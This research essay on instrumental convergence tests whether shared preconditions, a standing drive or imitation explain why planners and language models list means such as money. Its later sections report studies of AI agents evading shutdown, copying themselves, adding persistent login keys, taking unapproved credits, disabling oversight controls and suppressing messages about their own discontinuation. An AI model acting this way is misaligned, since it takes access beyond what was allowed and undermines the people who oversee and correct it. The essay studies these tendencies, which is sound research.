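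How much this problem damages the planning account depends on the claim being made. Claims about the share of goals that need a piano are open to the same manipulation, since adding ten colors of boat party to the list of goals would change that share. The additions would not change what a recital requires. The planning account is more vulnerable when someone divides one fact into several, as when a modeller replaces "money" with separate grants for three tasks. One can at least check whether a single sum of money would pay for any of the three, whereas it is harder to say how to determine the number of outcomes a sheep-counting machine has.

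Thorstad's last objection is that a real agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street might value that at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. The number of crimes a person might commit also isn't evidence that they are likely to commit any. AI systems get their goals from training, which is imperfect but far from random. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers try to specify good reward functions but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

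Later theorems move closer to real systems. Clark reports that Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the results from optimal policies to a broad class of decision-makers whose objective can be replaced with another. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only goals that fit an agent's training, and argued that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad's objection, because an agent could really have acquired a goal that fits its training data. But the argument assumes that training leaves the agent with such a goal, and it is not based on experiments with trained systems. Tarsney doesn't defend the view that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, but points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be reason enough for concern.

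This objection does little to weaken the planning account when the goal is known. If an aid agency asks a planner how to open a clinic, the plan will need money even though the goal is benign, and the reason is clear without imagining the planner with different values. A claim that the same means turn up for a wide range of goals still requires choosing a range, but the tasks people actually give to planners are a more defensible choice than every possible permutation of a reward function.

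## What the account predicts about the means a planner lists

When a planner answers a request, we can inspect its list of the means that somebody has to obtain before the work can go ahead. If shared preconditions explain why money and access appear on so many lists, the lists should change when a plan's needs change or when some of those needs are already met. We can work out these changes exactly in the survey, clinic and app example.

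### Means already in hand

A planner turns only unmet preconditions into subgoals, so it should not list a means that is already available. Suppose the three tasks are equally likely, and the planner picks the method with the fewest missing facts, breaking ties at random. The table gives the chance that each means appears on the list, depending on what the organization has at the start.

| Means | Starts with nothing | Starts with access | Starts with money | Starts with both |
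|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 67% | 61% | in hand | in hand |
| Access | 56% | in hand | 50% | in hand |
| Volunteers | 22% | 28% | 11% | 11% |
| Partner | 22% | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| Staff | 22% | 11% | 17% | 0% |
| Licence | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Money comes first when the planner already has access, and access comes first when it already has money. When it has both, the survey and the app need nothing more, so two requests in three produce an empty list. The third request is for the clinic, which still needs a licence, a partner or volunteers. Two of the nine methods use staff, but neither is for the clinic, so staff never appear in this column.

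Already having one of the means also affects how often the planner lists the others. The planner lists volunteers more often once the organization has access, because the survey then needs only volunteers or money.

The prediction is only about means that somebody has to obtain, so a plan may still mention an existing budget to say what it will pay for. Money can also return to the list if the plan requires two payments and the budget covers only one.

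### Cheap substitutes

Suppose the organization starts with nothing, each means takes ten hours to obtain, and the planner minimizes the total hours. Every method then takes 20 hours, and money appears on 67% of lists. If a new volunteer bureau cuts the time for finding volunteers to one hour, the planner will always use access and volunteers for the survey, and money and volunteers for the clinic. The app's lists stay the same because none of its methods use volunteers. Overall, volunteers rise from 22% of lists to 67%, and money falls to 44%.

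If volunteers still take 10 hours but money takes 20, the planner avoids money for the survey and the app. Money's share falls to 33%, all of it from the clinic, which has no method without money. If a shared means takes longer, it should therefore drop out of plans only for tasks that have a substitute.

A planner that compares exact totals would switch methods to save a single hour, but real planners usually work with estimates. LAMA, the landmark-guided planner, estimates the cost of a fact as zero if it already holds. Otherwise, it uses the cost of the cheapest action that adds the fact, including an estimate for that action's own preconditions. Richter and Westphal also made LAMA add 1 to the cost of every action to keep it from pursuing long series of free actions. Five free actions then count as 5, while two actions that cost 1 each count as 4. LAMA may therefore still choose to use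 money when a free substitute takes many actions.

### Vague requests

A vaguer request leaves more methods open, and those methods have fewer specific means in common. Suppose the planner must write its list before choosing a method, and includes whatever at least half of the open methods need. For a clinic run by volunteers, it lists money and volunteers. For a clinic of any kind, it lists only money. If it may do any of the three tasks, it lists money, which six of the nine methods need, and access, which five need.

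A planner that listed only what every method still open to it requires would also list money and volunteers at first, and then only money, but it would list nothing for the vaguest request.

The effect disappears if we look only at finished plans. Once the planner has picked a method, its list has two items, however vague the request was. If the planner chooses at random, money and access make up 50% of the items for the clinic and 67% for the survey or the app. For the vague request they make up 61%, which is the average over the three tasks. To see the predicted effect, we have to ask for the means before the plan, or collect many plans for the same vague request and look for what they have in common.

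### Early and late means

Generic means should usually come early in a plan and specific ones late. If hiring staff or getting a licence takes money, the planner has to raise the money first. An organization that hasn't chosen a task also has a reason to start with money, because money helps with all three tasks and a licence helps only with the clinic. When neither reason applies, either kind of means can come first. Someone who has settled on a clinic with a partner, and doesn't need money to find the partner, can look for the partner before raising money.

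The order of the steps in a plan may differ from the order in which the planner thinks of them. A backward planner finds the need for a licence before the need for money to pay for it. If it wrote down its subgoals as they came up, it would list money last, although money comes first in the plan. A test of this prediction should therefore ask for steps in the order someone would carry them out.

### Means that no method mentions

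Suppose a single phone call to a donor would provide both money and access. A STRIPS planner that has the call among its actions can use it in place of two separate steps. An HTN planner can list the call only if one of its methods includes it, because every step in an HTN plan has to come from breaking down the original task.

Geier and Bercher, in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, study a version that relaxes this rule. The planner must still break down the original task with the given methods, but it can then insert other actions wherever they help. Geier and Bercher cite a complaint by Kambhampati and colleagues that HTN planning makes an agent less flexible in situations the methods' writer did not anticipate. With task insertion, the planner could add the donor's call to any method that needs money or access.

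Even money may be missing from an HTN planner's list. If the methods for the clinic require money but contain no step for raising it, a planner without money rejects them all and reports no plan. A STRIPS planner with a fundraising action would make money a subgoal.

### How planners bring shared requirements forward

Some planners look for shared requirements before they search for a plan. Suppose one of them, LAMA, has to open the clinic, and each of the three methods is a single action. Working back from the goal, LAMA finds that all three actions need money, so money is a landmark. Each action also needs either a licence, a partner or volunteers, and these three alternatives together form a disjunctive landmark. The goal itself, the open clinic, is the third landmark.

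During the search, LAMA estimates how far a state is from the goal by counting landmarks. Richter, Helmert and Westphal, in *Landmarks Revisited*, give the estimate as

*n* − *m* + *k*,

where *n* is the number of landmarks, *m* is the number reached so far, and *k* is the number that the planner has reached and lost but needs again. For the clinic the estimate starts at 3. Raising money lowers it to 2, while getting access leaves it at 3, so the search favors states in which the organization has money. If it has money from the start, the estimate begins at 2 and more fundraising doesn't lower it.

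The last term covers means that run out. Suppose buying the licence uses up the whole budget and opening the clinic also takes money. Once the organization has the licence, the planner has reached two of the three landmarks but needs one of them, money, again, so the estimate is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Another fundraiser lowers the estimate to 1.

LAMA also gives priority to actions that reach a landmark whose predecessors it has already reached. Whenever it finds a state with a better estimate than any before, it takes the next 1,000 states from the queues for these actions. But this doesn't always put the generic means first. If finding a partner requires no money, LAMA gives finding a partner and raising money the same priority.

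To limit the number of combinations, LAMA forms disjunctive landmarks only from facts that share a predicate, and from at most four of them. So it can find the second landmark if the modeller wrote "has licence", "has partner" and "has volunteers" as three cases of "has", but not if each fact has its own predicate.

Richter and colleagues tested landmark counting on problems from 31 planning domains. A planner with no other guidance solved 25% of the problems on average without landmarks and 84% when it counted them. A planner that already had a good estimate of the distance to the goal improved only from 87% to 88%, which suggests that the estimate already contained much of the information landmarks provide. Disjunctive landmarks helped most in a domain where a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Because "ball in left or right gripper" was a landmark for every ball, picking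 up a second ball before leaving the room counted as progress, and the resulting plans were 23% shorter than those of the planner without landmarks.

HTN planners can use shared requirements to abandon unworkable plans early. In *A Look-Ahead Technique for Search-Based HTN Planning*, Olz and Bercher describe a planner that examines all its remaining tasks before it works on the first. It tracks which facts could still be true at each point in the best case, and rules out any method whose inferred preconditions are not among them. If a task has only one method left, the planner commits to it at once, even if the task comes late in the sequence. If a task has none left, the planner abandons that branch of the search.

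Suppose the organization has money, access and staff, but must spend all the money on an advertisement before building the app. The method that needs money is then impossible, and the one that needs a partner was never possible, so the planner immediately settles on access and staff. If the task after the advertisement is the clinic instead, all three methods fail for lack of money, and the planner abandons this branch before planning anything. It considers the need for money early in its search, although the clinic comes last in the plan.

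Out of 892 problems, the technique raised the number solved from 709 to 744 with one way of estimating distances and from 645 to 711 with another. In a block-stacking domain with several robot arms, the planner discarded 59% of the states it examined, compared with about 3% without the technique. Olz, Höller and Bercher (2023) built the technique into a planner called PANDADealer, which they report won every track for tasks in a fixed order at that year's International Planning Competition.

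HyperTensioN, which won the same category in 2020, has a simpler device called Pullup. Magnaguagno, Meneguzzi and de Silva (2026), in *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition Optimizations*, explain that Pullup takes any precondition of an action inside a method that no earlier step could bring about and makes it a precondition of the method as well. The planner can then check for the money before it starts on a method that will need it ten steps later. With a limit of 60 seconds per problem, Pullup alone raised the number of problems solved from 370 to 391. A single domain accounted for 14 of the 21 extra problems, so the gain from checking requirements early depends heavily on the domain.

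### Telling needs, drives and imitation apart

A planner may list money for reasons other than the plan's needs. It may have a standing drive for money, or it may imitate people, who often put a budget near the top of a plan. A language model trained on human writing could do this without working out what any step requires. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the means is money.

| Change | Needed precondition | Standing drive | Imitation | Explanations that agree |
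|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Money appears | Money appears | Money appears | All three |
| Someone supplies money in advance | Drops out, unless the plan needs more | Stays | Drops out if people usually omit it in such cases | Imitation may agree with either of the others |
| Money becomes useless | Drops out | Stays | Stays if people rarely write about such cases | Drive and imitation |
| Money becomes costly | Drops out only where a cheaper method avoids it | Stays, or becomes rarer for all tasks alike | Changes as it does in people's plans | Possibly all three |
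| Money gets an unfamiliar name | Stays | Stays if the system recognizes it | Drops out | Need and drive |
| The request allows only a method without money | Drops out | Stays | Drops out if people's plans for that method omit it | Need and imitation |

The first row covers the most familiar evidence for instrumental convergence. All three explanations predict that a system will list money as a means for a concert, a newspaper and a clinic, so more examples of this kind won't help to choose between them.

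Making money useless for the task separates need from drive and imitation as explanations for why a system lists fundraising. For example, the request could say that the city provides everything the clinic needs and that no supplier accepts payment. If the system still lists fundraising, it may have a drive to acquire money or be imitating ordinary plans, but it may also have overlooked the condition. A tester can check for this oversight by asking the system separately whether the suppliers accept payment.

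Giving a resource an unfamiliar name separates imitation from the other two. A classical planner doesn't use the English meaning of "money", so replacing the word with "dax" everywhere changes only that word in the plans. Splitting money into three separate grants, by contrast, changes what one acquisition can be used for. With a language model, the request has to say which steps need dax and how to get it. If it also says that people exchange dax for goods and services, the model may treat dax as money and go back to imitating.

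Narrowing the request distinguishes the drive explanation from the other two. If the user asks for an app built with only access and staff, the plan doesn't need money, and people writing such a plan would probably leave it out too. A system with a drive for money would still include it.

Making money harder to obtain is a weaker test, because money may then appear in fewer plans under all three explanations. Comparing tasks helps. When money took 20 hours to obtain, the planner dropped it for the survey and the app but kept it for the clinic. A planner with a drive for money might also stop listing it if it took long enough to obtain, but the drive wouldn't explain why money disappears from plans for the app sooner than from plans for the clinic.

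Imitation is the hardest of the three to distinguish from planning, because people also plan around what their steps require. A system that imitated them perfectly would produce the same lists as a good planner in every situation that people often write about. The tests therefore need unusual situations. The donor's phone call could serve as one if the request described it and no ordinary plan for a clinic contained anything like it. A system that works from the preconditions and effects of actions should use the call, while an imitator would probably miss it, much as an HTN planner does when its methods omit the call.

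A single system may also list money for different reasons on different occasions, so comparing frequencies is better than looking for a yes or no. Suppose a system lists money in 90 of 100 ordinary plans and in 30 of 100 when money is useless. Those 30 could come from a drive, from imitation or from misunderstanding the request. If the system lists money in only 5 of 100 plans when it is still useless but has an unfamiliar name, imitation probably accounts for about 25 of the 30.

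## Evidence from people and language models that write plans

Unlike classical planners, people and language models could include money in a plan because they have a drive for it or are imitating familiar plans, even when no step requires it. Some psychology experiments on how people choose subgoals rule out drives and imitation almost completely.

### Where people put their subgoals

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway et al., 2014) reports four experiments in which undergraduates learned their way around small networks of states. Every move led with certainty to a neighboring state, and the students could always go back. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* describes the first experiment. Forty people learned a network of two clusters joined by a single link. They never saw a map and learned only which places were neighbors. They were then asked to choose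 one place for a "bus stop" that would make later trips cheaper, and they tended to choose one of the two places at the ends of the link.

Counting landmarks shows why this was a good choice. If each cluster has five places, there are 90 possible trips from one place to another. Each end of the link is a landmark for 58 of them: all 50 trips between the clusters, and the 8 trips within its own cluster that start or end at it. If the clusters have enough internal connections, any other place is a landmark only for the 18 trips that start or end at it.

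People in such an experiment have no prior drive for one node in an unfamiliar network and no customary answer to imitate, so the pattern of routes best explains what they chose. But they were preparing for trips they did not yet know about, like the forest ranger choosing a campsite, rather than listing what one particular trip required.

Correa and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested 806 people on 30 randomly chosen networks. They compared several theories of how people divide up a task. In Solway's theory, people look for the division that gives the shortest description of all the solutions, with parts they can reuse in many tasks. In Correa's, they look for subgoals that make planning easier without making the plans much worse. Correa's theory fitted the answers better than Solway's, but a rule of thumb fitted best. It ranks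 places by *betweenness centrality*, or how many of the shortest routes between other places pass through each one.

Betweenness is close to the share of a fact, defined earlier, if each trip is a task and each shortest route is a method. A place can have high betweenness even if some routes avoid it. People therefore seem to be sensitive to how many routes pass through a place, as well as to whether it is unavoidable.

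*Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* discusses a similar result for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. Its possible positions form three clusters with a bottleneck between each pair. In one version of the puzzle, two solutions take six moves each, but one crosses a single bottleneck and the other crosses two. The puzzle doesn't require any of these bottlenecks, because a player can always take the other route. The number of moves gives no reason to prefer either solution, yet earlier experiments had found that players were sensitive to the bottlenecks.

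People may still bring habits from real maps and buildings to these tasks. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks developed humanlike subgoal preferences when they learned to travel through such graphs. These networks had no human plans to copy, so the preferences can arise from the task alone.

None of these networks contains anything like money, since people don't use up a bottleneck by passing through it and can't stockpile locations. The experiments support the idea that planners notice what many plans share, but they can't show whether people stop acquiring a resource once they have enough.

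### How people judge a means that serves several goals

In goal systems theory, Arie Kruglanski and other psychologists study goals and means as a network of associations, and call a means *multifinal* if it serves several goals. *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Köpetz, 2007) proposed that people with several goals in mind concentrate on multifinal means, because these let them avoid choosing between the goals. They should then think of fewer means for any one goal. For example, the organization described earlier has three methods to choose from if it only wants a survey. If it also wants an app and can obtain only two facts, it can use only the survey method that needs money and access.

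People don't always favor widely shared means. Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski (2007) found that the more goals people associate with a means, the less effective they judge it to be for each one. They called this the dilution model. A promoter who thinks of money as useful for everything might therefore judge it less effective for getting a hall than a friendship with a hall owner, even if both would work equally well.

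This is evidence against any version of the account in which planners prefer a means *because* many goals share it. The planning definitions don't imply such a preference, but dilution could lead people to avoid using money when a substitute is available. Money would then appear in fewer of their plans than we would expect from counting the methods.

The number of substitutes also affects people's attachment to a means. *Diluting Identity* treats social groups as means to goals. In the first two of its four studies, people identified less with a group when they could readily think of other groups that served the same goal. This fits the prediction that planners give up a means more easily when it has substitutes, although identifying with a group is not the same as choosing it for a plan.

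People may also undervalue means they know they need. UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping* summarizes six experiments by Franklin Shaddy and Ayelet Fishbach, in which people invested less time and money in something when they saw it as a prerequisite for another goal. For example, people may put less into a diet if they think of it only as a way to run a faster 5K. If people had a general drive toward means, we would expect them to invest more. However, these experiments measure how much people value prerequisites, not how often they include them in plans, and someone who resents paying a deposit can still list it as necessary.

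### Whether language models plan or repeat familiar plans

Language models are trained on many human plans, so imitation is a more serious possibility for them than for people in an unfamiliar network. One way to test for it is to give them formal planning problems with meaningless names for facts and actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) did this with standard benchmark tasks. With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, the landmark-guided planner. All the models did worse with meaningless names, but the strongest still solved many tasks.

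A plan that solves a renamed task must satisfy the preconditions of every step, so a model can't have produced it just by remembering what people usually write. The drop in performance suggests that familiar words also help. But the study counted solved tasks, not which means each plan used, and a valid plan may include unnecessary steps.

Arghal and colleagues, whose small model sometimes fetched useless keys, also trained decoders to read its upcoming moves from its internal activity. After the model had reasoned about a grid, the best decoder identified its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, a decoder identified all of the first five moves in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore holds some information about later moves in advance, but this doesn't show that it worked them out from preconditions.

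### InstrumentalEval

He and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The first three correspond roughly to continued operation, access, and computing power. The other three mainly concern oversight. None of the six is about money.

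*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behavior. The baseline was OLMo-3-7B-Think after it had learned to imitate example answers but before any training on preferences or rewards.

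| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behavior | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The scenarios and what they required were the same at every stage, so the rise and fall must come from changes in the model's answers or in how the judge, GPT-4o, interpreted them. The judge's reliability is a concern because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with it on 69% of answers on average and on only 55% at the peak. The fall doesn't seem to be limited to one model size, since the rate for a larger model in the same family dropped from 35.5% to 22.4% between the first and last stages.

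These rates are weak evidence about shared preconditions. The judge looked for *unintended* intermediate goals that nobody had explicitly requested, so an ordinary budget in a plan for a concert would probably not count. Some scenarios also encourage the behavior. In one, the model organizes a climate conference that influential skeptics plan to attend, and it is asked for any steps that "humans may not immediately notice", so it may propose a hidden step simply because it was asked for one.

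Wording can have an even larger effect than training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested six versions of Qwen3 with one of two short texts added to the end of each scenario. One encouraged the model to keep working without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other required it to be transparent and accept being overridden. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. For the 30-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, the rate was 81.7% with the first text and 2.8% with the second. The gap was smaller for versions without that training. For example, the basic 30-billion-parameter model had rates of 60.0% and 25.4%. Hoscilowicz reports no rate without an added text, so we can't tell how much each text contributed.

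If these models have a drive for continued operation or access, a few words are enough to suppress most signs of it. But the second text forbids several of the behaviors the benchmark measures, including self-copying and resisting shutdown. A planner would avoid those steps once the request ruled them out, and a model imitating people would write like someone who follows the rules. A large drop in these behaviors is therefore consistent with all three explanations.

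### What models take beyond a task's needs

A better way to look for a drive is to count only what a model takes beyond what its task requires. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, did this with seven models administering a Linux computer, defining the minimum resources and permissions each task needed. For example, a model that has to configure remote login may change the login settings, but if it also adds its own key so that it can always get back in, that counts as power-seeking.

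Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four versions of the instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the records and flagged 51, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. The corrected rates ranged from 0% to 5.6% across models. Before correction, scores averaged 0.9% for acquiring resources and 0.3% for self-preservation. As a check, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told one model to acquire extra privileges and persist despite signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

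The low rates are evidence against a strong general drive for resources or access in these models, but not against shared preconditions, because the scoring excludes everything a task needs. The judge also ignored routine use of administrator rights, so the study may have missed some unnecessary access. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because of confusion. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on them without being asked.

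The rate rose from 1.0% for tasks that took at most five turns to 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20, possibly because a model struggling with a task has more reason to think extra permissions might help. Difficulty could therefore produce behavior that looks like a drive but would disappear if the task became easier.

Two versions of the instructions warned the model that failing too many tests would lead to its termination. The warning did not increase power-seeking in general, since the uncorrected rate was 1.0% with only the warning added and 2.0% without it. But Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate was below the required 70%, and gave the threshold as its reason. The warning had made passing tests a precondition for continued operation, so a planner with continued operation as a subgoal would do this. A conscientious administrator might do the same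 without any interest in keeping the job.

### When a means becomes useless or indispensable

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to a direct test by varying whether a means was useful. The study gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent short of cloud-computing credits can take them from another team without approval. In others, it can use someone else's more privileged account or disable the controls that are about to end a training run. The shortcuts thus include ways to gain money, access and continued operation.

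Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. A program, rather than another model, scored the runs by checking the state of the computer afterward, except in two cases that the researchers decided by hand. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows six of the versions. The first and last counts were published, and the others were calculated from the published differences between versions.

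| Version | Policy on the shortcut | Is the shortcut useful? | Official route | Runs with the shortcut, of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | Yes | Open | 4 |
| Success described as critical | Forbidden | Yes | Open | 4 |
| Unclear policy | Vague | Yes | Open | 14 |
| Permitted | Allowed | Yes | Open | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Allowed | No | Open | 1 |
| Official route blocked | Forbidden | Yes | Blocked | 37 |

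The account predicts a drop like the one from 17 runs to 1 when a means becomes useless. An agent with a drive for credits or privileges would still have had a reason to take them, since the policy allowed it. The increase from 4 to 37 also fits, because the shortcut changed from one option among several to something every successful plan needed. Describing success as critical made no difference, which is consistent with the account because the description added no new need.

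Even with the official route blocked, the agents left the shortcut alone in 173 of 210 runs, and they completed the task in only 12% of the runs that could be scored. This also makes sense in planning terms, because if an agent's goal includes obeying the policy, no plan can achieve it, and the agent should report that. In one version of the budget task, which left a shortfall of 500 credits, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1 broke the rule and took exactly the 500 credits it needed from another team, though this is only one run.

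Imitation remains a possible explanation, because people rarely take useless shortcuts either. In a separate review, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts taken for the sake of the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 78 it connected the shortcut with the task's objective. A person might have done and written the same. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none, so the evidence comes mostly from a few systems.

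In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that models' behavior was much less sensitive to usefulness. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 settings, and used language models to judge whether each sample contained a specific unsanctioned action. For example, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. They varied 12 features of each setting independently, including whether the action would achieve its purpose.

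That feature had only a small effect. Giving the model a goal, or describing a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, had a much larger effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond less to consequences than to the details that stand out in a story, which would be closer to imitation than to planning from preconditions.

The two studies' results may differ because their models learned in different ways whether an action would work. Wiedermann-Möller's agents could use tools and inspect files. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their cues about usefulness were often subtle, while threats and conflicts sometimes took up several paragraphs. They did not systematically check whether models had understood the cues, and they had adjusted the settings until unsanctioned behavior appeared. The *Instrumental Choices* comparison is therefore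 better evidence about usefulness, but it is based on 18 shortcuts in 420 runs, and neither study tests whether the same means recurs across unrelated goals. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests.

### Agents without a task, and means that outlast one

A drive to gather resources should be easiest to see when an agent has no task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which six models operated continuously, with a memory but no assigned task. The agents' behavior fell into three patterns, which were building projects, investigating their own thinking, and philosophizing about their own nature. Gathering resources was not one of the patterns. This is only weak evidence against a drive, because the experiment did not set out to offer the agents money or computing power, and such broad patterns can hide small acquisitions made during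 a project.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) also let an agent choose its own tasks, and observed that these tasks followed the statistical patterns of the model's training data. So imitation can affect which goals a model picks as well as which means it lists. The paper observed one system informally and did not count the means involved.

There is some evidence that an agent can keep a means as a goal after it stops being useful. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents in an investment simulation, where some had to pursue an instrumental goal for a while before returning to their original one. At the end, a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the agents' stated goals. The longer the instrumental phase had lasted, the further the stated goals were from the original. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never stated a drifted goal in 240 runs,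 though the classifier was based on the same model.

An agent that still seeks a means after its plan has stopped needing it has a drive by the definition used earlier, like the agent that collected spare keys out of habit. But a language model also reads its own earlier actions, so it may just be continuing their pattern. One could distinguish these explanations by replacing the record of the instrumental phase with a summary of the current situation.

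Researchers have also varied how much of a resource agents receive. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained small models to work within a stated limit on steps, tokens or calls to outside services. The trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when the limit was higher. They called outside services much more on harder tasks, but the number of calls changed little with the limit, as one would expect if they used what the task needed. However, the study measured how much the agents used, and they had no way to acquire a larger budget.

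### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies gives the planner a means in advance and checks whether the planner still lists it as something to obtain. The renamed planning tasks come closest to a test with unfamiliar names, but nobody counted which means stayed in the plans after the renaming. A decisive experiment would include both tests and use goals whose exact requirements the researchers know.

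Researchers could write 60 goals from unrelated fields, such as opening a clinic, staging a concert and mapping a forest. Each request to the language model would describe the available actions, what they require and what they change, and would list ten possible means, some of them irrelevant to the goal. An ordinary planning program could work out which means a plan needs. A second program could compare the model's choices with that answer, so no language model would have to judge whether a choice looked like power-seeking.

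Each goal would come in six versions, because money would be missing, already supplied, or useless (no action can use it), and in each case would have either its usual name or an invented one. The model would first choose from the menu what somebody still has to obtain, then write the plan in a separate session. Another question would test whether the model had understood the request.

Researchers should give people the same requests. Without people's answers, they would have to guess what an imitator would write and could explain almost any result as imitation. Requests are most informative when people often get them wrong, for example by listing a budget out of habit when everything is free. A model that made the same mistakes under the usual name, but not under the invented one, would probably be imitating people. If a model answered correctly where people went wrong, its answers would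 be harder to explain as imitation.

The experiment would have to be larger than InstrumentalEval. It would need about 300 independent plans per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% at the 5% significance level. Plans for the same goal tend to resemble each other, so five plans for each of 60 goals would be more informative than 60 plans for each of five goals. Even with 60 goals, the researchers might need more than 300 plans per version, because the five plans for each goal would not be fully independent.

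A second part would use agents that can act and measure how much they acquire. Suppose a task costs exactly 500 credits and the agent is allowed to get more by pressing a button. The table compares an agent that obtains what it needs with one that has a drive to get another 500 credits however many it already has.

| Credits supplied | Obtained if the agent meets the need | Obtained if it always wants 500 more |
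|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 800 | 0 | 500 |

The two agents would behave the same way in the first row but differently in the others. The request should state the exact cost and say that no other task will follow, since an agent might otherwise have a good reason to keep a reserve. The researchers could then make the cost uncertain, announce a second task, or reward the agent for repeating the task as often as possible. If needs explain the behavior, the agent should obtain more only when one of these changes gives it a use for more.

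They should also offer the same credits when the goal doesn't require them. If an agent obtained credits only for goals that required them, and stopped at the required amount, shared preconditions would explain the convergence well. If it kept pressing the button at 800 credits, whatever the goal and under either name, a drive would explain its behavior better.
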